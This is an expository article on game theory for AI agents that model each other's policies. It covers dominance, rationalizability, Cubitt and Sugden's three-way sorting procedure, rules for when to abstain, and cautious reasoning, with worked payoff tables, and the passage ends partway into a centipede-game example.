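# AI agents that predict each other's policies, and when they should abstain

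## Games, beliefs about other players, and the option to abstain

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what others choose. AI agents face such choices whenever they share a setting with other agents. How well a driverless car does at a junction depends on what the other driver does, and a software agent that splits a job with a second agent cannot finish it if the second one drops out. Each agent has to predict the others, which may be predicting it in turn. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, a rational agent should therefore ask how to respond to opponents who have their own beliefs about what it will do.

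By reasoning about the other agents, an agent can sometimes show that an action is its best choice under every reasonable expectation of what they will do, or under none. Often it can show neither, but it still has to do something, even if that means stopping, asking a question or handing the decision to a person.

### Games and policies

In its simplest form, a game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. A strategy specifies a player's move at every point where that player might have to move, including points that the strategy's own earlier moves rule out.

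In reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, a policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the vocabularies of game theory and reinforcement learning term by term. In a one-shot game, where everyone moves once, a policy is a strategy. A mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, is a stochastic policy in reinforcement learning. A co-player is any other agent in the same game, whether partner or rival.

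The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard small example. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs run as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the row player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.25, the row player's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs in the four cells, weighted by probability: 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. The column player, who defects more, expects 2.625.

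### Beliefs, best responses and dominance

In this setting, a belief is a probability distribution over the co-players' actions. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that games need no special theory of rationality, because other agents' acts are, "like chance events, natural disasters and acts of God", facts about an uncertain world. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff under the agent's belief. An agent is rational if it plays a best response to its belief, even if that belief is foolish.

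If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability q to its co-player cooperating, it expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1 from defecting. Defecting is better by q + 1, which is positive for every q. The agent therefore doesn't need to predict its co-player, because defecting is the best response to every belief it could hold. The same is true of the co-player, so both defect and get 1, when both could have gotten 3 by cooperating.

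Defecting here strictly dominates cooperating, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the co-player does. A mixed strategy can also strictly dominate an action. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one risky action gives 4 if the co-player goes left and 0 if right, another gives 0 and 4, and a safe action gives 1 either way. Neither risky action beats the safe one in both cases, but a coin toss between them has an expected payoff of 2 in both, so the agent can discard the safe action.

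The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out the standard lemma that an action is strictly dominated if and only if no belief about the co-players makes it a best response. In the example, an agent should take the first risky action if it thinks left is more likely, and the second if it thinks right is more likely. At even odds each is worth 2, so no belief makes the sure 1 a best response.

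The lemma requires every player to believe that the co-players' choices do not depend on its own, which matters a good deal for agents that can predict each other. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks its co-player will match its action with probability m, whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3m and defecting has one of m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better when m exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. Two copies of one program might have good reason to hold a belief like this, and dominance then no longer shows that cooperating is irrational.

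One action weakly dominates another if it never yields a lower payoff and yields a higher one in at least one case. For example, an action that always yields 1 weakly dominates an action that yields 1 if the co-player goes left and 0 if the co-player goes right. An agent certain that the co-player will go left would be indifferent between the two. To rule out the second action, the agent must give at least a little probability to everything the co-player could do.

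### Repeated deletion and common knowledge of rationality

Once an agent has ruled out some of its co-player's actions, it may be able to rule out more of its own. In a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ann picks a row and Bob a column:

| | r | l | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **x** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **y** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Bob gets a higher payoff from l than from r in every row, so he will not play r. Ann's action z gives her 4 against r and 0 otherwise. Once r is eliminated, x gives Ann a higher payoff than z in both remaining columns, so she can eliminate z. No further actions can be eliminated, and each player has two left.

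The first deletion requires only that Bob is rational. The second requires that Ann is rational and believes Bob is too. If she thought he was 60 percent likely to play r anyway, z would be worth 2.4 to her and every other option at most 1.8. Longer games require further layers of belief, in which Bob relies on what Ann believes about him, and so on. An agent that learns only from its own rewards can find the first round of deletions in its data, as Garrido-Merchán points out, but none of the later ones, because those depend on how the co-player reasons.

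Rationality is mutual knowledge if every player knows that all of them are rational. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, and the game theorist Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976. Much of the technical work uses common belief instead, where each player is certain (probability 1) but could in principle be wrong.

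If the players are rational and commonly believe that they all are, each of them plays an action that survives the repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. Conversely, for any combination of surviving actions, one can describe rational players who commonly believe that they are all rational and who play that combination. The economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently introduced the closely related idea of rationalizable strategies in 1984. In two-player games, the rationalizable actions are exactly those that survive this deletion.

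With three or more players, the two sets match only if a player may believe that the other players' choices are correlated. Suppose Charles has three actions. The first earns him 3 if Ann goes up, the second earns him 3 if Ann goes down, and the third earns him 2 if Ann goes up and Bob goes left, or if Ann goes down and Bob goes right. Each earns him 0 otherwise. If he thinks those two combinations are equally likely and no others can happen, his expected payoff is 2 from the third action and 1.5 from each of the others. If he thinks Ann and Bob choose independently, the third action is never best. So an agent facing two copies of the same program may have a good reason to play an action that it should never play against two unrelated players.

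Common knowledge of rationality helps an agent predict the other player in some games more than in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it implies that both players defect. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, it rules out neither face, because each is a best response to some belief about the other coin.

When dominated actions are deleted repeatedly, the order of deletion makes no difference under strict dominance but can change the result under weak dominance. Repeated deletion under weak dominance can also undermine its own reasoning. A player drops a weakly dominated action because the co-player might do anything, but later rounds rule out some of the co-player's actions, which may remove the reason for the earlier deletion.

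Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, compare common knowledge of rationality to the frictionless surfaces of mechanics, because both are meaningful idealisations that nobody expects to find in the real world. They also recall an earlier argument by Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s modelled players as computing machines that each try to simulate the others' reasoning. Binmore took the resulting infinite regress to show that perfect rationality is unattainable.

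### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection, but many games have several. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) gives a coordination game in which both players earn 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. It has three equilibria: both choose the first, both choose the second, or both randomise, choosing the first with probability 1/3.

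Common knowledge of rationality does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium, though people often assume it does. In the coordination game, one player may expect the first action and the other the second. Each then plays a best response to its own belief, and both get nothing. Rational players are in equilibrium if they predict each other's actions correctly, but being rational does not ensure that they will. Common knowledge of rationality is not necessary either, because rational players whose predictions are correct are in equilibrium whatever they believe about each other's rationality.

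Brandl and Brandt show that weaker assumptions are enough for almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They require that all the actions a player might plausibly take be best responses to the same belief, and that plausible actions stay plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. In these games, the two conditions single out exactly the actions that the unique equilibrium uses. In the coordination game, they don't rule out any of the three equilibria, so they offer little help to an agent that hopes to cooperate with a stranger.

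### Three verdicts on an action, and three ways to abstain

Repeated deletion sorts actions into two piles, the deleted and the rest. As Cubitt and Sugden (2009), in *The Reasoning-Based Expected Utility Procedure*, observed, the second pile mixes two different things, because failing to show that an action is irrational is not the same as showing that it is rational. Their remedy is to look at every allowable belief, meaning every probability distribution over the co-players' actions that the agent's reasoning has not ruled out. An action is permissible if the agent can show that it is a best choice under all of these beliefs, and impermissible if the agent can show that it is a best choice under none of them. Otherwise it is undecided. (Their full procedure repeats this sorting, using each round's verdicts to narrow the beliefs for the next.)

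In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is permissible and cooperating is impermissible. An agent can never find all of its actions impermissible, because at least one of them is best under any given belief. If it rules out all but one, the remaining action is permissible. But an agent can easily find all of its actions undecided, as in matching pennies, where both actions are.

"Abstaining" can mean withholding a verdict on an action. The agent calls the action undecided, which describes the state of its reasoning and has no effect on the world. The word can also mean taking a fallback action, which the agent's designers chose for cases where its reasoning reaches no conclusion. This can be any action, even a bold one. For example, a program might defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma whenever it cannot predict its co-player. The co-player then gets a payoff of 0 or 1, just as it would if the program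 had concluded that it should defect.

Finally, an agent may decline to act by staying out, stopping, refusing or passing the decision to someone else. It can do this only if the game includes declining as one of the moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player must either cooperate or defect.

An option to abstain can help players coordinate even when nobody uses it. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ann can end the game at once, with 2 for each player, or go on to a second stage in which she and Bob choose simultaneously. Going on makes sense for her only if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to choose the action she hopes for. If Bob sees her go on and takes her to be rational, he can infer that she expects that action from him and will play her matching one. His best response is then to choose the action she hopes for.

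### A worked example: whether to join a project

Suppose an agent can join a project or abstain. Joining yields 4 if the co-player also joins and −6 if it does not. Abstaining yields 0 either way. If the co-player joins with probability p, the expected payoff of joining is 4p − 6(1 − p), or 10p − 6. This is zero at p = 0.6, so joining is better than abstaining when p is higher.

Joining is permissible if every allowable belief puts p above 0.6, and impermissible if every one puts p below 0.6. If the allowable beliefs range from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected payoff of joining ranges from −1 to 2, so joining is undecided. Abstaining is also undecided, because it is better than joining only when p is below 0.6. The agent withholds its verdict on both actions, but it must still choose one.

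Expected utility theory can't be applied here without a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities as one of four major challenges to the theory. One response is a worst-case rule of the kind Gilboa and Schmeidler formalise in *Maxmin expected utility*. The rule scores each action by its lowest expected payoff over the whole set of probabilities and selects the action with the highest score. Joining scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, so the agent abstains. Randomising doesn't help, since joining with probability r scores −r. Another response is to treat the midpoint of the range, 0.65, as the true probability. Joining is then worth 0.5, so the agent joins.

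| Allowable beliefs about p | Expected payoff of joining | Verdict on joining | Worst-case agent | Midpoint agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1 to 3 | permissible | joins | joins |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | −1 to 2 | undecided | abstains | joins |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | −2 to 1 | undecided | abstains | abstains |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | −4 to −1 | impermissible | abstains | abstains |

Garrido-Merchán gives a similar case in which the agent cannot abstain. One action wins a prize of 10 with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and another wins it with probability 0.7. An agent that uses the midpoint of the range picks the first action, for an expected payoff of 7.5 rather than 7, while an agent that assumes the worst case picks the second, for 7 rather than 6. More data about the average outcome would not make the two agents agree, because they are optimising different things.

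Neither rule is obviously right. The worst-case agent ignores the top of the range. With beliefs from 0.59 to 1 it would still abstain, passing up an expected payoff of up to 4 to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.1. The midpoint agent treats 0.65 as its belief when the range is 0.5 to 0.8, though nothing in that range favours 0.65 over 0.55. Which mistake is worse depends on what the payoffs represent. The midpoint rule seems sensible if −6 is a wasted afternoon, but if it is a collision, most people would want the car to wait.

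Common knowledge of rationality does not help with this choice if the co-player has the same payoffs, earning 4 if both join, −6 if it joins alone and 0 if it abstains. Neither action is strictly dominated for either player, so rationality alone does not rule out any p from 0 to 1. A narrower range, such as 0.5 to 0.8, must be based on something else, such as the co-player's past behavior.

Knowing the co-player's policy would help the agent a great deal. Suppose the co-player also holds beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 about the agent. If the co-player follows the worst-case rule, it will abstain, so p is 0 and joining is impermissible. If it uses the midpoint, it will join, so p is 1 and joining is permissible. With the same payoffs and uncertainty, two worst-case agents earn 0 each and two midpoint agents earn 4 each. To predict its co-player, an agent therefore needs to know what the co-player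 does when it, too, can't determine whether joining is permissible.

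## A procedure that sorts strategies into permissible, impermissible and undecided

In the joining example, the range of allowable beliefs was given. Cubitt and Sugden derive it from the game in their reasoning-based expected utility procedure, published in its final form in 2011. A player starts with no opinion about what anyone will do and sorts everyone's actions as far as it can. It then uses the results to narrow what each player may believe, sorts again, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. The procedure applies to one-shot games with finitely many actions in which every player knows everyone's payoffs.

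### Two lists and two rules

A categorisation gives each player two lists, one of permissible actions and one of impermissible actions. No action can be on both lists, and an action on neither is undecided. Every list starts empty.

The allowability rule turns these verdicts into predictions. Ann's belief about Bob is allowable if it gives a probability above zero to every action on his permissible list and zero to every action on his impermissible list. It may give his undecided actions any probability, including zero.

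The assignment rule then uses the allowable beliefs to classify each player's actions. As before, one of Ann's actions is permissible if it is best under every allowable belief and impermissible if it is best under none. An action that ties for best counts as best. The same test applies to Bob's actions, using his beliefs about Ann, and either player can do this reasoning for both.

Ann gives impermissible actions zero probability because she takes Bob to be rational. The requirement that she give every permissible action positive probability needs more defence, because Bob may have several permissible actions and never play some of them. In their 2014 paper, Cubitt and Sugden defend a similar requirement by assuming that tie-breaking is private. When several actions are equally good, rationality doesn't determine which one Bob takes, and Ann has no access to whatever does.

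### Game 1, stage by stage

Cubitt and Sugden illustrate the procedure with the following game, in which Ann picks a row and Bob a column:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **first** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |
| **second** | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **third** | Ann 2, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **fourth** | Ann 0, Bob 2 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |

If Ann thinks Bob will play *left* with probability p, she expects 1 from *first*, 1 − p from *second*, 2p from *third* and 0 from *fourth*.

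At stage 1 the players may believe anything. Bob gets the same from *left* and *right* unless Ann plays *fourth*, in which case *left* gives him 2 and *right* gives him 0. *Left* is therefore a best choice whatever he believes, which makes it permissible. *Right* is a best choice only if he is certain that Ann won't play *fourth*, so it stays undecided. For Ann, *fourth* is worse than *first* in every case, so it is impermissible. Each of her other actions is best under some belief. *First* is best if p is at most 1/2, *third* is best if p is at least 1/2, and *second* is best only if p is 0, when it ties with *first*.

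At stage 2 Ann has to give *left* some probability, because it is permissible for Bob. *Second* is then worth less than 1, so it is impermissible. Bob has to give *fourth* a probability of zero, which removes the only case in which *left* was better for him than *right*, so *right* becomes permissible too.

At stage 3 Ann must give positive probability to both of Bob's actions, so p lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can still be above or below 1/2, so *First* and *Third* stay undecided. No list changes, so the procedure halts.

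| Stage | Added as permissible | Added as impermissible | What Ann could believe about *left* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *left* | *fourth* | any p from 0 to 1 |
| 2 | *right* | *second* | p above 0 |
| 3 | none | none | p above 0 and below 1 |

The procedure eliminates *second* at stage 2 because it classified *left* as permissible at stage 1. Repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions cannot take this step, because it does not record which actions a player has shown to be rational.

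Pacuit (2015) observed in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games* that the players end up with different problems. Bob has two permissible actions and only has to pick one, since either is rational. Ann has no permissible action. *Third* earns her more than *first* if p is above 1/2, but she has no probability for how Bob will pick.

Pacuit adds that Bob might have a single best action if he thought Ann could be irrational. If he saw even a 1 percent chance of her playing *fourth*, *left* would be worth 0.02 more to him than *right*, and he would play it. If Ann knew this about him, she would play *third* and earn 2. So in this game Ann could work out what to do if she knew that Bob slightly doubted her rationality, but not if their rationality were common knowledge.

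### Why a verdict, once reached, stands

The procedure relies on a property that Cubitt and Sugden call monotonicity. If a player learns more about its co-players, meaning that their lists gain actions and lose none, all its earlier verdicts on its own actions still hold.

Under the two rules, only undecided actions can change status as the lists grow. Longer lists place more conditions on beliefs, so the set of allowable beliefs shrinks. If an action was best under every belief in the larger set, or under none of them, the same is true in the smaller set. The set never becomes empty, because no player's actions are ever all impermissible.

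The procedure therefore never reverses a verdict. The lists start empty, so the stage 1 lists contain everything on the starting lists. By monotonicity, the stage 2 lists then contain everything on the stage 1 lists, and so on. The procedure also halts, because every stage except the last adds at least one action to a list, and Game 1 has only six actions to add.

The order in which a player records verdicts doesn't affect the final lists. Suppose a careless player records only some of the verdicts available at each stage, but always at least one new one if there are any. It can't reach a verdict that a careful player, who records them all, would not, because it reasons from shorter lists. It also misses none, because it stops only when its lists yield nothing new. Its final lists contain the careful player's empty starting lists, so by monotonicity they also contain the careful player's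 lists from stage 1 and every later stage. In Game 1, a player who overlooks *left* at stage 1 and records only that *fourth* is impermissible will find both *left* and *right* permissible at stage 2 and rule out *second* at stage 3, reaching the same lists one stage late.

Trost (2014) asks in *An Epistemic Rationale for Order-Independence* whether there are weighty reasons to prefer procedures that don't depend on order. The need to predict other agents seems to be one. If two agents both run this procedure, each knows the other's final lists without knowing the order in which the other's code steps through the game. If the result depended on that order, each would need to know it too.

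Order-independence does not require monotonicity. Luo, Qian and Qu (2019), in *Iterated elimination procedures*, identified a weaker condition that is enough for elimination procedures in general. It has to hold only along the paths that an elimination can take.

The restriction to finite games matters more. Crescenzi notes that in infinite games, even the result of deleting strictly dominated actions can depend on the order of deletion. Suppose a player earns whatever whole number it names. Every number is worse than some larger one, so the player could delete them all at once. It could also delete all of them except 7 and then stop, because no remaining number is better than 7. The order stops mattering if a player may delete an action for being worse than one it has already deleted, but in this example the player would then have no actions left.

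### Comparison with deleting dominated actions

Game 2 shows what the procedure adds to strict dominance. Both players earn 1 if Ann plays *first* and Bob plays *left*, and both earn 0 otherwise:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **first** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **second** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Strict dominance deletes nothing here, because *second* is as good as *first* if Bob is certain to play *right*. Under Cubitt and Sugden's procedure, *first* and *left* are permissible at stage 1, since neither can do worse than the alternative. At stage 2 each player has to give the other's permissible action some probability, so *second* and *right* become impermissible. This is surely the right answer, because it would be odd for Ann to play *second*, which can't gain her anything, just because she is certain that Bob will play *right*, which can't gain him anything either.

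The procedure deletes everything that repeated strict dominance deletes, because it applies the same zero-probability rule and also requires beliefs to give permissible actions positive probability. Without this second requirement, it would delete exactly what repeated strict dominance deletes.

Repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions also solves Game 2, but it goes wrong in Game 3, which Larry Samuelson discussed in 1992:

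| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **first** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **second** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

*First* weakly dominates *second*, since it earns Ann the same against *left* and more against *right*. Once *second* is dropped, Bob gets 1 from *left* and 0 from *right*, so *right* is dropped too. But Ann's only reason for dropping *second* was that Bob might play *right*. If he won't, both of her strategies earn her 1. Cubitt and Sugden call this undercutting. They find it hard to see how valid reasoning could work this way, because a conclusion that follows from some premises should not be undone by other conclusions from the same premises.

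The procedure classifies *first* as permissible in Game 3 and leaves the other three actions undecided. To rule out *second*, Ann would need to know that *right* is permissible for Bob. *Right* is a best choice for him only if he thinks *second* is at least as likely as *first*, which he cannot establish or rule out from the game.

Game 4 switches Bob's payoffs, so that he wants to play *right* if Ann plays *first* and *left* if she plays *second*:

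| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **first** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **second** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Weak dominance deletes *second* and then *left*. This time the later deletion supports the earlier one, because *second* is worse than *first* once *left* is gone. Cubitt and Sugden's procedure still finds *first* permissible and stops there, since it requires each verdict to be justified at the stage where the player reaches it. The requirement matters because the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which Ann plays *second*, Bob plays *left*, and each gets 1. To rule out *second*, a player must already have ruled out that possibility, and can't do so by assuming the result.

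Any deletion that their procedure makes is also possible under weak dominance, if one deletes in a suitable order. In practice people usually delete all the weakly dominated actions at once, and then the two methods can contradict each other. Game 5 is an example:

| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **first** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| **second** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
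| **third** | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 | Ann 2, Bob 0 |

Bob never does better with *centre* than with *left*, and he does worse if Ann plays *third*, so *centre* is weakly dominated. Deleting all weakly dominated strategies at once removes both *centre* and *right*. The next step removes *third*, because it earns Ann nothing against *left*. This leaves *first* and *second* for Ann and *left* for Bob.

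Cubitt and Sugden's procedure takes four stages to sort all six actions:

1. *Left* is permissible for Bob, since it always gives him 1, and *right* is impermissible, since it always gives him 0.
2. With *right* out of the way, *first* always earns Ann 1 and is permissible, while *third* always earns her 0 and is impermissible.
3. With *third* out of the way, *centre* always gives Bob 1, just as *left* does, so it is permissible.
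4. Ann now has to give *centre* some probability. *Second* earns her nothing against it, while *first* earns her 1, so *second* is impermissible.

The methods give different results for *centre* and *second*. Weak dominance eliminated *centre* because Ann might play *third*, then eliminated *third* without restoring *centre*. If one instead deletes only *right*, and then only *second* and *third*, *centre* is no longer weakly dominated. That order leaves *first*, *left* and *centre*, which are exactly the actions that Cubitt and Sugden's procedure classifies as permissible.

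The two methods differ in how they treat an action that has survived so far. Weak dominance requires a player to give it some probability, although a later round may delete it. Cubitt and Sugden's rule requires this only for actions already shown to be permissible, which no later stage can delete.

### What the procedure leaves open

The procedure provides no guidance on undecided actions. Cubitt and Sugden acknowledge in their 2014 paper that a player using only the reasoning available to her in the model cannot determine whether such an action is permissible.

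How much this matters depends on whether she has another permissible action. In Game 3 Ann can play *first* and ignore *second*. In Game 1 she has no permissible action and needs a fallback. Under the worst-case rule from the joining example, she would play *first*, which guarantees 1, because *third* could have an expected payoff close to nothing. The midpoint rule doesn't settle the choice, because *first* and *third* are worth the same at 1/2, the midpoint of her range.

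Cubitt and Sugden suggest that the procedure could replace expected utility with another theory of choice, such as one that distorts probabilities before weighting payoffs by them. But the worst-case rule would break monotonicity if its picks counted as permissible. In the joining example, an agent with beliefs from 0.5 to 0.8 abstains under this rule, but joins if better information narrows the range to 0.7 to 0.8. An agent can still use the rule after the procedure halts, but if it adds its fallback action to the permissible list before then, it loses the guarantee that earlier verdicts will stand.

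At stage 1 every belief is allowable, so an action is permissible only if it is at least as good as every alternative whatever the co-players do, and impermissible only if it is strictly dominated. In many games no player has an action of either kind, so every action is undecided and the procedure halts at once.

That happens in the Battle of the Sexes, a standard coordination game that Pacuit describes with two restaurants. Ann and Bob want to eat together, but Ann prefers Indian food and Bob prefers French. If they meet, each earns 2 at their own favourite and 1 at the other's. If they don't, both earn 0. Ann should go to the Indian restaurant if she thinks Bob is at least 1/3 likely to be there, and Bob should go to the French one if he thinks Ann is at least 1/3 likely to be there. No action is ruled out and none is secure, so all four stay undecided.

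Pacuit also presents a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that does produce an answer here. Each player starts with a leaning, a probability for each of its own actions, and knows the other's leaning. Each then repeatedly shifts towards actions that would do better than its current leaning against the other player's. Suppose Ann starts with a 20 percent probability of choosing the Indian restaurant and Bob with 90 percent. If each responded immediately to the other's leaning, Ann would go to the Indian restaurant, expecting Bob there, and Bob would go to the French one, expecting Ann. If they deliberate in small steps instead, both settle on the Indian restaurant. Skyrms showed that whenever this kind of deliberation stops changing the leanings, they form a Nash equilibrium.

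The model gets further because it also assumes that the players' initial leanings and the rule by which they revise them are common knowledge. Two copies of one program might satisfy this assumption, but strangers would not, and the problem of choosing a restaurant arises mostly between strangers.

The assumption that everyone knows the payoffs is also demanding, because many of the verdicts above depend on exact ties. Suppose that in Game 2 both players earned 0.01 instead of 0 when Ann plays *second* and Bob plays *right*. *Second* would then be Ann's best choice if she were about 99 percent sure that Bob would play *right*. *First* would no longer be best for Ann under every belief, and *left* would no longer be best for Bob under every belief. The procedure, which sorted all four actions in the original game, would sort none of them. An agent that has to estimate its co-player's payoffs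 will rarely know them that precisely.

The assumption that tie-breaking is private can also fail. If Bob is a program whose code Ann can read, and the code breaks ties in favour of *right*, then in Game 1 Ann should set p to 0. *Second*, which the procedure has ruled out, is then as good as *first*.

### Other accounts of cautious reasoning

Since Samuelson's objection, several economists have defended the deletion of weakly dominated actions by representing a player's beliefs as a ranked series of probability distributions, called a lexicographic probability system, instead of a single distribution. The player compares actions by the top distribution and uses the lower ones only to break ties. The player can then believe that one action is infinitely less likely than another without believing it is impossible.

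This resolves the undercutting in Game 3. Ann's top distribution puts all probability on *left*, so *first* and *second* tie. Her next distribution gives *right* some probability, and *first* does better against *right*, which breaks the tie. She can conclude that Bob will play *left* and still have a reason not to play *second*.

Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, base weak dominance on beliefs of this kind. Their cautious player rules out no consequence that could affect its payoff. They show that, in models with a rich enough variety of beliefs, the actions that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions are those consistent with cautious rationality and common cautious belief in it.

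So weak dominance can be made coherent. The disagreement with Cubitt and Sugden is about how much weight to give an action that a rational co-player would not take. They give it none, while the lexicographic approach gives it just enough to break ties. Neither is right for a co-player that malfunctions one time in a hundred. The malfunction should get an ordinary probability of 0.01, which can outweigh a difference in payoff against a rational co-player as well as break ties.

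Players who agree that they should be cautious can still disagree about what to do. Asheim and Perea (2019), in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*, give an example with two firms, each of which brings one of three goods to market. The entrant picks a row and the incumbent a column:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Y** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Z** | 1, 6 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

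The entrant earns 1 if it makes a different good from the incumbent and 0 if it makes the same one, so it wants to make the good that the incumbent is least likely to make. The incumbent always does better with x than with y. Repeated deletion of weakly dominated actions therefore removes y, and the entrant then chooses Y, the good that the incumbent has no reason to make.

Under another concept, proper rationalizability, the entrant must regard each of the incumbent's actions as infinitely less likely than any action the incumbent prefers to it. Since x is better than y for the incumbent, the entrant expects to do worse by making X than by making Y. An incumbent that understands this regards X as infinitely less likely than Y, and against both Y and Z it earns 2 from y and 1 from z. This makes z a worse mistake than y, and therefore a less likely one, so the entrant should choose Z.

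A third concept, full permissibility, selects sets of actions, and under it both Y and Z are acceptable for the entrant. Asheim and Perea consider all three concepts reasonable.

Under Cubitt and Sugden's rules, y is impermissible at stage 1, which makes Y permissible at stage 2, and the procedure halts with the other four actions undecided. The entrant can safely make Y, but the incumbent has no safe action, because z is still its best choice if it thinks the entrant is more than 2/3 likely to make X and will otherwise make Y. Under all three of the other concepts, the incumbent should make x, because they allow it to regard some of the entrant's actions as far less likely than others. Cubitt and Sugden's lists only specify whether an action's probability is zero, more than zero or unrestricted.

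Asheim and Perea's algorithms start from every possible ranking of the co-players' actions by likelihood and eliminate rankings round by round. For proper rationalizability, a form of monotonicity ensures that eliminated rankings stay eliminated. The kind of belief behind weak dominance lacks that property, so their algorithm for it needs an extra clause that keeps earlier eliminations in force.

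## Two drivers and three hotel guests, where common knowledge of rationality breaks down

The sorting procedure often halts with actions still undecided, and a better account of common knowledge of rationality would not necessarily settle them. The standard model of common knowledge in game theory does divide actions into those a rational player might take and those a rational player would not. Cubitt and Sugden (2014) add a modest requirement of caution to that model and apply it to three small games. In one game the model implies more than the players could know, and in another it treats two drivers in identical positions differently. In the last game, which has three players, no such model exists.

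### States of the world

The standard model comes from Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). It starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each state fixes everything a player might be unsure about, including what every player does. A player's information partition divides the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the actual state, but cannot tell the states within that group apart. Each player also has a prior, which assigns a probability to each state before the player learns anything.

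Suppose Ann and Bob play Chicken, in which each can yield or go. Each gets 6 if both yield and 0 if both go. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. There are three equally likely states: both yield in state 1, only Ann yields in state 2, and only Bob yields in state 3. Ann can't tell state 1 from state 2, and Bob can't tell state 1 from state 3, as if each had received a private instruction.

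In states 1 and 2, Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to yield or go. Yielding is then worth 4 to her and going is worth 3.5, so she yields. In state 3 she knows that Bob yields, so she goes and gets 7 instead of 6. The same reasoning applies to Bob with the roles swapped. Both players are therefore rational in every state, and in this model whatever is true in every state is common knowledge. Each gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 if they randomised independently in equilibrium.

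The pattern of play in this example is a correlated equilibrium, which means no player can gain by switching from its assigned action, given what that action reveals about the others. Aumann proved that if the players share a prior and are rational in every state, their play forms a correlated equilibrium.

Such a model sorts all of a player's actions into those the player takes in some state and those it takes in none, so no action can be undecided. The players also know which actions are in each group because, as Aumann argues, they cannot be unsure about each other's partitions or priors. A state that left these open would be incompletely described, and the modeler would have to split it into several states.

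The model does not show how the players came to know all this. Aumann recognised that some of a player's information comes from outside signals and some from reasoning about the others, such as the conclusion that nobody will play a strictly dominated strategy, but he did not think the distinction mattered much for his purpose. Cubitt and Sugden's puzzles suggest it matters once players are cautious.

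### Caution and independence

Cubitt and Sugden keep the states, partitions and priors, but do not require the players to share a prior. They add two conditions on beliefs.

Independence means that each player treats everyone's choices, including its own, as uncorrelated. The Chicken example violates this because Ann learns something about Bob from her own instruction. Many strangers have no such shared signal, so a general model should be able to describe players without one.

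Caution means that if an action is rational for one player in some state, the other players assign it a probability above zero in that state. The argument for caution is the same as the one for the sorting procedure, that tie-breaking is private.

Together, the two conditions mean that an action is on a player's "played" list exactly when it is a best response to the player's beliefs. Under independence, a player learns nothing new about the others from its own choice, so an action that is best for it in one state is best in all of them. Caution then requires the others to give that action some probability, and they can do so only if the player takes it in some state.

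### A small centipede game

Ann moves first and can stop, which leaves both players with 0. If she goes on, Bob can stop, which costs Ann 1 and gives him 3. If he also goes on, Ann can stop and leave both with 2, or go on once more, which gives her 1 and Bob 5. Longer games of this kind are called centipede games. Cubitt and Sugden have both players choose a complete strategy in advance:

| | Bob stops | Bob goes on |
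|---|---|---|
| **Ann stops at once** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann stops later** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann never stops** | −1, 3 | 1, 5 |

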